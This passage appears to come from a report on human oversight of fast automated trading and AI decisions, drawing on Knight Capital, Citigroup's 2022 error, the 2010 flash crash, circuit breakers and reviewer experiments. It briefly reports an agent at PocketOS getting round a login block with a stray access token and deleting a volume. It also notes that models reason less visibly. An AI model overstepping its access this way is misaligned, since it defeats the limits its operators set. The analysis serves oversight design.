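Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring tool had no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits Knight had set, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly find out where the positions came from.

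Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Removing the latest change is often the right response to a software fault, but it works only if the previous version was safe, and here the previous version contained the fault. The team could have stopped the trading by disconnecting the router, even without knowing the cause, and then investigated.

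### Why $10 million a minute misleads

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. The cost of each minute of delay probably varied, because Knight's own trades moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of the trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. As Knight bought more shares, it overpaid by more and the shares became harder to sell again.

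As a simple illustration, suppose that Knight traded at a steady pace and that its loss on each share grew in proportion to the size of its position. The total loss then grows with the square of the time:

| Trading stopped after | Loss at the average rate | Loss if it grows with the square of time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $6 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $51 million |
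| 30 minutes | $307 million | $204 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $460 million |

Under this assumption, the first minute cost about $0.2 million and the last about $20 million. The real figures would differ, because the failed fix probably increased the pace partway through and the final loss also depended on prices after the trading stopped. But stopping early would probably have saved much more than the average implies.

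Software could have stopped the trading much earlier than any person. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second. A limit that low might sometimes have interrupted normal trading, but even a limit 50 times higher would have stopped the orders within a minute.

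### 711 warnings and one click

A trader at Citigroup in London had to confirm a mistaken order before it took effect, and did so twice. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the incident. The two UK regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million for weak trading controls.

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's deal, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for the dollar value. One unit was worth about $7,700, so the resulting basket of 349 orders was worth $444 billion.

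The trader checked the basket's value in one field on the screen. The price feed for that field was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader, who had expected to see 58 million, continued. Other fields showed the correct value.

At 8:56 am a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all at once. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. Its warning was at the bottom of the list and omitted the basket's value because of the missing data. A second pop-up showed that orders worth about $196 billion remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

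Approval fatigue may have contributed if traders often saw long lists of minor warnings, but the design alone made the important one hard to find. The regulators' figures show what happened to the $444 billion:

| Outcome | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system didn't accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
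| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the total. Some of this was luck, since the seven orders failed because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday. The $1.4 billion that traded was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

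The hard blocks missed so much because they applied a $2 billion limit to each order separately. A limit on the whole basket would have stopped all the orders. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced such a limit in 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion, but the London desk didn't have one.

The trading algorithm also limited the damage by spreading its sales over the day. It received orders worth $189 billion but sold less than 1% of that amount in 14 minutes. This gave people more time to find the mistake, just as slowing a post's spread gives moderators more time to review it.

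### Alerts in six seconds, a decision in 14 minutes

Citigroup's software generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds. The team that normally watched for them was on leave. The team covering for it didn't pass the alerts on. Its staff phoned other desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed a warning at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

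The trader noticed the error at 9:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's deal correctly. The risk system showed a negative position of $800 million, which was growing quickly, when it should have shown a positive one of about $1.1 billion. The trader went back to the order screen, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. Noticing the error had taken about ten minutes, and identifying and cancelling the orders took another three and a half.

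Within two weeks, Citigroup introduced a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London and cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. It also tightened a control that suspends trading in a share when its price moves too far. Staff had raised the control's threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

### Checks before trading

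The US market access rule dates from 2010, so it already applied to Knight. It requires brokers to have controls that block two kinds of order before they reach the market:

- orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit
- orders that appear to be mistakes, because their price or size is outside set limits or because they duplicate earlier orders.

Brokers must also review these controls every year. Knight had a price limit, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 customer orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

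Knight had also missed an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed the system involved but didn't check whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Brokers still break the rule. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists recent failings on its *Market Access Rule* page, including unreasonable limits, controls that leave out certain types of order, and temporary limits that firms didn't return to their original level. The last is the same kind of lapse as with Citigroup's 15% threshold.

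The EU's technical standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is more specific. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. They must also be able to cancel any or all of their untraded orders immediately, on every exchange they use. The UK kept the standard after leaving the EU, and the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) checked a sample of trading firms against it.

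The standard requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor trading as it happens, with alerts appearing within five seconds of the event. People must respond to the alerts "as soon as possible", but there is no fixed deadline. The five-second rule would have made little difference at Citigroup, where the alerts appeared almost at once and nobody acted on them.

Another provision requires the system to switch itself off after a trading strategy has run a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated person turns it back on. In Baum and Laux's terms, this replaces a switch with a gate, because trading stops even if nobody reads an alert. With a suitable limit, this provision could have stopped Knight's router early.

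The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gives non-binding advice on how firms should apply the standard in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing followed a review prompted by the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, where some of Citigroup's orders had traded. ESMA says traders shouldn't be able to override a hard block or avoid it by splitting an order into smaller ones. For soft blocks, it recommends requiring traders to take an active step, such as re-entering the order's details. That might have helped at Citigroup, because a trader is more likely to notice a wrong figure when retyping it than when clicking "OK".

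### What regulators say about AI traders

Neither incident involved AI. Knight's router ran conventional code that a technician had failed to update, and Citigroup's trader typed a number into the wrong box. The cases are evidence about fast software and the people who supervise it, not about how often AI traders make mistakes. Both became public because controls failed, while orders that hard blocks stop rarely make the news, so these two incidents can't show how often the blocks work.

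ESMA included AI in its briefing because firms now use it widely in algorithmic trading. The EU's trading rules apply to AI even though they don't specifically mention it. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI trading as high-risk, so its strict obligations for high-risk systems don't apply, but the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

ESMA warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. It advises firms to consider retesting a model after retraining it, and expects them to be able to explain how AI affects their trading decisions. Firms that use another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

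Requiring a person to approve orders doesn't exempt a firm from these rules. If software has chosen an order's price, timing or size, ESMA still counts it as algorithmic trading. This is sensible, because a person can approve an order that should have been stopped, as Citigroup's trader did with a $196 billion basket.

### What carries over to AI

A limit on a firm's total position works the same way whether an order comes from old code, a typing mistake or an AI model. The lesson from Knight, to stop trading first and investigate afterwards, also applies in all three cases. It may matter even more with AI, because there may be no single line of code to find and fix.

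Limits on individual orders may be less useful against errors by AI traders. Knight's and Citigroup's errors were enormous, and Citigroup's basket was more than 7,000 times its intended size. But an AI trader that misreads the news could place a long series of normal-sized orders at reasonable prices, and each would pass the price and size checks. Only a limit on the total position or on losses would stop it, and staff watching the orders might notice nothing unusual until the losses grew.

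An AI agent might also look for a way around a block. Knight's router could only follow its code, but the agent at PocketOS responded to a login problem by finding an access token in an unrelated file. A trading agent whose large order was blocked might split it into smaller ones. Firms therefore need limits on the combined size of an agent's orders, enforced by a system the agent has no permission to change.

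A kill switch cancels only orders that haven't traded, so the firm is left with the positions the program has already built up. Some of those trades may be hedges, and stopping halfway could leave the firm with more risk than before. The EU standard requires firms to plan how they will manage open orders and positions after a shutdown. With an AI trader, staff might have to take over positions they didn't choose and don't fully understand.

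## The 2010 flash crash: pausing markets and cancelling trades

An exchange can pause trading for everyone at once and cancel some completed trades, which a broker's kill switch can't do. US exchanges used both powers in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010) that the Dow Jones share index fell 573 points in five minutes and regained 543 in about a minute and a half.

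### A sale with no limit on price or speed

Staff of the SEC and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash together, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary of their report. The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A mutual fund group wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the contracts sold.

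| Time (pm) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling, and high-frequency traders, whose software trades in fractions of a second, buy many of the contracts |
| 2:41–2:44 | Those traders start selling too, and the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The E-Mini falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
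| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:45–3:00 | Some individual shares trade for a penny and others for $100,000 |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The program sold faster as trading volume rose, as if high volume meant the market could absorb more sales. But much of the volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Just before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. In an earlier sale, the same fund group had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

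### What five seconds could do

CME's software paused trading after the E-Mini dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in half a second, according to testimony by CME's Duffy (2010). During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade (IFM, 2011).

The five-second pause could interrupt a chain of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level and can push it low enough to trigger more of them. It also let buy orders build up before any more sales went through. It was too short for anyone to investigate the crash.

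The joint report partly credits the pause for the recovery, because selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during those five seconds. Trading reopened close to the day's low, and the price then rose by more than 40 points, according to CME Group. The big seller's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes while the price was rising, so the price must have recovered because buyers returned, not because the seller had finished. The pause probably helped, but one event can't prove it, and buyers might have returned anyway because prices had just dropped 5%.

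In the second half of the crash, people needed much longer than five seconds. Many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to work out whether the prices were real. In the SEC interviews described in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), many of these firms said they had cut back or stopped trading because they didn't know what was going on. Meanwhile, other people kept sending sell orders. Shares in Procter & Gamble went from 23% down to 36% down within about a minute, then rose more than 25% in the next five minutes.

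Most prices had recovered by 3:00 p.m., so firms took roughly 15 minutes to check their data and return. Their separate pauses made the fall worse because they removed buyers while the selling continued, whereas a pause by the exchange stops buying and selling at the same time.

### The 60% cut-off

After the market closed, the stock exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities met that test. According to the Independent Directors Council (2010), a fund industry group, about 70% of the cancelled trades were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single share.

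Traders complained that the cut-off was too high and that the exchanges had chosen it by an opaque process. Someone who had sold at 61% below the earlier price got the shares back, but someone who had sold at 59% below did not. Financial Advisor's *Herds and bubbles* describes an investor, Gary Pinder, who had set a stop-loss order on a fund at $49.17. The price skipped past that level, a computer sold his holding at $41.15, and the fund then rebounded to $57.71. He had sold at 29% below the later price, far too small a gap for the trade to be cancelled.

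Cancelling a trade can also hurt the other party. Suppose a share falls from $40 to $10. A trading firm buys it at $10, sells it at $35 as the price recovers, and expects a $25 profit. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, the firm has sold a share it doesn't own. Buying a replacement at $40 turns the profit into a $5 loss. Firms told investigators that they considered this risk when deciding whether to keep trading. Uncertainty about cancellation can therefore drive buyers away while prices are falling, when they are most needed.

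Cancelling a trade returns the shares and the money, but not what either party lost on other trades because of it. A seller who used the proceeds to buy something else still owns that purchase. Linked trades may also be on another exchange with its own rules. The stock exchanges set their standard for cancelling trades on the evening of 6 May, while several options exchanges decided the next day to cancel some of theirs.

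### How to get a trade cancelled now

US exchanges now set the thresholds in advance. IEX's *Clearly Erroneous Rule* gives the procedure at one stock exchange:

1. The broker whose mistaken order traded asks for a review within 30 minutes of the trade. An exchange officer can also start a review without a request.
2. The exchange checks whether the trade is eligible. Trades outside regular hours are. Trades during regular hours usually aren't, unless the price bands described below didn't cover the stock or weren't working, or the trade happened during a halt. There are a few other exceptions, such as a wrong reference price for a newly issued share.
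3. An official compares the price with a reference price, usually that of the last trade before the disputed one.
4. The official normally decides within 30 minutes of the request, and at the latest before regular trading starts the next day.
5. Either party then has 30 minutes to appeal to a panel of one exchange representative and two people from uninvolved member firms. A firm that appeals and loses pays $500. If several exchanges have ruled together on a very large number of trades, their decision is final.

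The price gap that qualifies depends on the share price, the time of day and how many stocks the error affects:

| Reference price or event | Regular hours, stocks without price bands | Outside regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5–19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

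FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* applies the same thresholds to off-exchange trades, and FINRA generally follows an exchange's decision on similar trades.

This is near-real-time review, since most cases should end within an hour of the trade. However, the thresholds measure only price, so a broker that buys a million shares by mistake instead of a thousand will normally have to keep them if it paid close to the market price.

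### Why most of Knight's trades stood

Knight Capital's 4 million trades on 1 August 2012 were clearly a mistake, but few were far enough from the normal price to be cancelled. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak report in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where the price was at least 30% away from the opening price. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and reached $14.76. By the SEC's count, Knight had traded almost 150 other stocks, and the exchange cancelled none of those trades.

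Knight asked the SEC that weekend for an exemption that would have reduced its burden, and the SEC refused (Lincoln Daily News, 2012). Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, later argued in a speech that a blunder by a few employees shouldn't put a whole firm at risk (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches*, 2012). Schapiro replied that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" (Financial Planning, *Schapiro*).

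Schapiro had the better argument. The people who traded with Knight couldn't have known that its orders were a mistake, and some had probably resold the shares or hedged them within minutes. Cancelling the trades would have moved part of Knight's loss to them. It also wouldn't have helped people who had traded with someone else at prices that Knight's orders had distorted.

Knight would probably recover even less under today's rules, because its unwanted trades took place during regular hours, when few trades are eligible for cancellation. If it asked for a review only when the trading stopped, after 45 minutes, it would also miss the deadline for trades from the first 15 minutes.

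### Price bands

Price bands have replaced most cancellations during regular hours by preventing extreme trades. According to Backpack Learn's *Circuit breakers*, the main US bands block trades more than 5% or 10% (depending on the stock) away from a reference price that moves with recent trading. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

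The first version, introduced in June 2010, paused a stock after its price had moved 10% within five minutes. It had no price band, so some bad trades went through before the pause. Nasdaq narrowed its rule for cancelling trades in 2022, explaining in an SEC filing that the bands already offered similar protection. A 2025 rule that another exchange filed with the SEC uses the percentages for cancelling trades to help set limits on incoming orders.

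Euronext, which runs the Paris stock exchange, has a comparable system, according to *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026). If an order would push the price outside the permitted range, the exchange either fills only the part of the order within the range and keeps the market open, or stops trading until an auction sets a new price.

These price bands move the decision to before a trade takes effect. Traders get a few minutes to find out what is wrong before anyone can trade at the extreme price, whereas cancellation requires an official to undo a trade that other people may already have relied on.

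### Do market-wide halts calm selling or speed it up?

Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading in all shares when an index falls too far. In the US, drops of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500 each stop trading for 15 minutes, and a drop of 20% closes the market for the day. South Korea's thresholds are 8%, 15% and 20%. Its first two halts each last 20 minutes and lead into a 10-minute auction, as Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) explains. The US also had market-wide breakers in 2010, but the Dow's largest fall on the day of the flash crash, 9.16%, wasn't enough to trigger them.

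A halt gives people time to correct a mistake or check a rumour, but it can't remove a genuine reason to sell. South Korea's main index triggered a halt on 28 July 2026, as investors worried about oil prices and US interest rates sold technology shares. It triggered another halt, the eighth of the year, the next day amid doubts about spending on AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

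Halts might even speed up a fall as prices near the threshold, because investors who fear being locked in have a reason to sell before trading stops. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues built a model in which prices become much more volatile near the threshold, making a halt more likely, and found support for it in market data. In their model, circuit breakers can leave investors better or worse off overall.

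Evidence from March 2020, when the pandemic set off halts in several countries, is mixed. The World Federation of Exchanges studied the four US halts and found, according to DerivSource's summary, that selling pressure eased afterwards and that traders held back just before the halts rather than rushing to sell. The sample is small, and the federation represents exchanges, which operate these halts. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, examined nine halts in six countries and found that price moves accelerated as the limit approached. But trading volume fell before most of the halts, so the cause may have been buyers withdrawing rather than sellers rushing in.

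China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% move and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and China then suspended the system. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. The small gap between the thresholds probably contributed, since investors returning from the first halt knew that another two-point fall would prevent them from selling until the next day.

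All these studies have trouble isolating the effect of circuit breakers, because a market reaches a threshold only on a day when prices are falling fast, and some acceleration beforehand would be likely even without a circuit breaker. A stronger test would compare equally bad days before and after an exchange changed its threshold. The evidence so far favors halts with widely spaced thresholds over China's design, but it doesn't settle how much such halts help.

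### Investigations that take months or years

Regulators also search trading records for manipulation after the market has closed. This retrospective review usually comes too late to cancel trades. Even IEX's rule for errors that last several days doesn't allow cancellation once a trade has settled, meaning the shares and money have changed hands. Regulators can still fine the people responsible and change the rules.

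| After the flash crash | Time since 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|
| Preliminary report | 12 days |
| SEC approves pauses for individual S&P 500 stocks | 5 weeks |
| SEC has the share-order data in one database | Over 3 months |
| Joint report | Nearly 5 months |
| US authorities charge a trader with manipulation | Nearly 5 years |

The trader was Navinder Sarao, who worked in London. The authorities alleged that he had contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders without intending them to trade, to mislead others about supply and demand. We can't tell from one case how long manipulation cases usually take, but even cases with no manipulation to prove can be slow. The SEC's order against Knight came more than 14 months after the faulty trades, and the UK fines on Citigroup took about two years.

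Scattered records caused part of the delay in 2010. Berman explained that the CFTC collected the E-Mini data within weeks because the contract trades on one exchange. For shares, every exchange had its own formats and databases, and a dedicated SEC team needed three months to combine the data. He argued for a single audit trail covering all orders. That would make suspicious patterns quicker to find, though investigators would still need time to show that a trader never meant the orders to be filled.

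## How well people review at different speeds

The reviews in the cases so far range from a click within seconds to an investigation that took years. If more time improved review, the slower reviewers should have caught more of the errors.

| Case | When review happened | What counted as an error | What reviewers caught | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight scans, Nottingham | Next morning | A difference that could change treatment | 56 in 993 scans | Complete records, but nobody checked the consultants |
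| Live chatbot supervision, Boston | During the chat | Distress, danger or a request to stop | No stops in 100 chats | Small study, misses unknown |
| Drafted replies to patients | Before sending | Four planted errors | About a third | Simulation with 20 doctors |
| Utah prescription renewals | Before the pharmacy | A renewal that neither physician accepted | 3% of recommended renewals | Company's own reviewers, no case counts |
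| Illegal posts | Mean of 6 to 286 days after posting | A post the platform judged illegal | Unknown | Large database without the posts nobody found |
| Community Notes | Hours to days after posting | A false post about two hurricanes | 5 of 50 had a visible note | Small sample |
| A coding agent's commands | Seconds before running | One planted dangerous command | 13.6% | 1,053 testers with nothing at stake |
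| An agent's finished code | Usually before merging | A fault in the code | Unknown | Many pull requests, no planted faults |
| Citigroup's orders | Before and during trading | One basket of the wrong size | Missed twice beforehand, caught after 14 minutes | One incident |
| Flash crash trades | After the market closed | A price at least 60% off | Over 20,000 trades | Complete, but a formula decided |

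These figures can't be ranked because most of them don't measure the share of errors that reviewers caught. Only the figures for the planted errors and the hurricane posts include a count of what reviewers missed. In Nottingham, an error was anything the consultant disagreed with, so the consultants caught every error by definition. Utah's 3% depends on both how often the software was wrong and how carefully the physicians read.

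The three real catch rates depend on different things. Biro's doctors needed medical knowledge to recognise a child's ketoacidosis. Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands but had little stake in the outcome. A note on X needs a volunteer to write it and people who usually disagree to approve it. In the first two studies, reviewers saw the planted errors at the same stage, before the decisions took effect, so the gap between a third and 13.6% can't be due to one review coming later than the other. To measure how timing affects catch rates, researchers have to vary only the timing.

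### Less time with AI advice

People do worse at a task when they hurry. In *The PERFORM Study*, residents in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. Adjusting for question difficulty raises the second figure to 56.5%. People who review AI output also see the AI's answer, which can compensate for having less time if it is right but can mislead them if it is wrong.

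Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Each time, the experts did half the images under a time limit. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), their reliance rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, experts followed wrong advice after making a correct judgement alone. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, but they were larger. There were only about 39 such errors in 560 estimates, so the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in frequency.

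A larger experiment on faces also leaves the question open. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether the photographs showed the same person, saw the answer from a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The system's help improved accuracy most at two seconds. When the system was wrong, its answer reduced accuracy by 44.4% at two seconds, 45.3% at five and 31.1% at ten, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The photographs disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants couldn't check them again. Reviewers who can still see the evidence might benefit more from extra time.

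Extra time can increase agreement with the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation when they had longer to decide. Whether this improves their decisions depends on how often the AI is right.

Research on essay writing suggests that a longer review helps mainly when reviewers use the time to form their own view. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and asked them to write a reasoned decision in either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot was available at the start, throughout, only near the end or never. People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but those who began on their own did better when they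 had 30. The extra 20 minutes substantially improved the work of those who had started alone and did little for the others. The study didn't test people checking a machine's decision, which is a different task.

Reviewers who choose their own pace often stop too early without realising it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Finding a fault creates extra work, so this difference doesn't prove that five more minutes would have helped them catch the faults they missed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, the programmer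 rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they need more time probably wouldn't help much.

### Making people wait or decide first

Designers can slow reviewers down on purpose. In medicine and aviation, checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people before they act on a first impression. Researchers call these methods cognitive forcing functions and have tested them with users of AI advice since at least 2021. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier studies found that the stricter versions improved decisions most but frustrated people.

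A short wait can improve how people review AI advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave people 30 science questions with advice from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. For each question, people answered alone, saw the AI's answer, gave a final answer and then rated their trust in the AI out of ten. In one group, anyone whose trust had risen above eight had to wait ten seconds after seeing the next piece of advice before answering. That group accepted wrong advice less often than a group with no pauses. In another group, anyone whose trust was low saw a message that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds before the advice appeared. This delay didn't help them make better use of correct advice. One pause targeted too much trust and the other too little, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the idea that a wait helps when people have something to think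 about during it.

The right time to intervene is when trust is high. In the same paper, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But the method relied on people reporting their trust after every question, and Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't infer it accurately from behaviour alone. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because each group had only about 30 people. Forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three forcing functions reduced the bias from AI recommendations.

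Another approach is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after assessing a case. Those who saw it before scored 85% and those who saw it after scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it before scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

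The trial mostly measured how well clinicians took up good advice, so its result is weaker evidence against deciding first than it seems. The AI alone scored at least 87%, compared with 75% for clinicians without it, so anything that made clinicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. A test of oversight would use cases in which the AI is wrong. The AI's second opinions may also have been less independent than intended, since the researchers saw signs that it was adapting its analysis to the clinician's answer.

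### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, an effect psychologists have found in baggage screening and radiology. This matters for AI oversight because a system's errors become rarer as it improves.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 2021 data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them, even though they knew the percentage in advance. Adding reviewers made this worse. If three people each independently catch 48.9% of the cancerous cells, a majority vote catches only 48.4%. Letting any one of the three raise the alarm would catch 87%, but would also cause more false alarms. The real gain would be smaller, because people tend to miss the same difficult images.

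People can still miss a lot when they have no time limit. In a field experiment, 290 people on a medical labelling app could take as long as they liked over each image. One cell in five was cancerous. When the practice images with known answers had the same mix, people missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the practice images were cancerous, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the real images hadn't changed. Some people may have hurried anyway, because they had to label at least 200 images to qualify for a prize.

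The largest improvement came from asking people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Majority votes among nine people giving yes-or-no answers missed about 28% of the cancerous cells. When people gave probabilities, and Epping and colleagues corrected these for the tendency to guess too low, groups of nine missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Neither change required slower review, but the correction required images whose true answers were already known.

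A recent mistake may keep reviewers alert for a short time. Dissanayake and colleagues also gave programmers tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and programmers caught about the same share of hidden faults before the visible failure as after it. If the pattern is real, a reviewer who sees one bad output a week will be less alert for most of the week.

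### Judging with the outcome in view

People who review a decision late usually know how it turned out, and this can distort their judgement. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem better or worse depending on its result, even if the person who made it couldn't have predicted that result.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to participants, giving them all the information the decision-maker had. Participants rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well. Those who were asked whether outcomes should count said they shouldn't, but still let outcomes affect their ratings.

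Experts also judge the same decision more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions with identical care, one ending in temporary injury and the other in permanent injury, and each anaesthetist saw only one version of a case. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

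An auditor of AI decisions could mistake a sound recommendation for an error because it ended badly, or approve a reckless action because it happened to do no harm. The second mistake is probably more dangerous, because a harmless near miss gives a company the chance to fix a problem before it causes damage. If PocketOS's agent had deleted an empty volume, a later reviewer might have overlooked the same use of a stray access token. Auditors can reduce the risk of both mistakes by judging the decision on what was known at the time and writing down their judgement before looking up the result.

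Reviewers also lose context over time. A programmer can explain this afternoon what they meant when they told an agent to "clean up" some files, but in six months the log will contain only the words. Other records were incomplete from the start, like the dispensing histories in Utah that may omit a new diagnosis. Records of an AI's reasoning may also reveal less than they used to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

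Software can search old records easily, but it is poor at detecting what they leave out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found this weakness in AI models that checked clinical notes. None of five kinds of remedy made the models good enough at detecting omissions to be used on single notes. According to the paper, Biro's doctors, by contrast, missed omissions about as often as other errors.

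### What late reviewers gain

Knowing the outcome also reveals errors that nobody could have seen earlier. In the Boston study, the diagnoses missing from AMIE's lists appeared only in later medical records.

Reviewers can detect some faults only by looking at many cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from "systemic" oversight, in which people review a system's behaviour over days or weeks and change the system. They give fairness between groups as an example. A reviewer can learn little about discrimination from one refused application, but may find across a thousand decisions that the software refuses one group more often than another with similar records.

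People who review decisions later can also choose when to work, and no patient or running program is waiting for them. This should help them concentrate, although none of the experiments here isolates the effect of interruptions.

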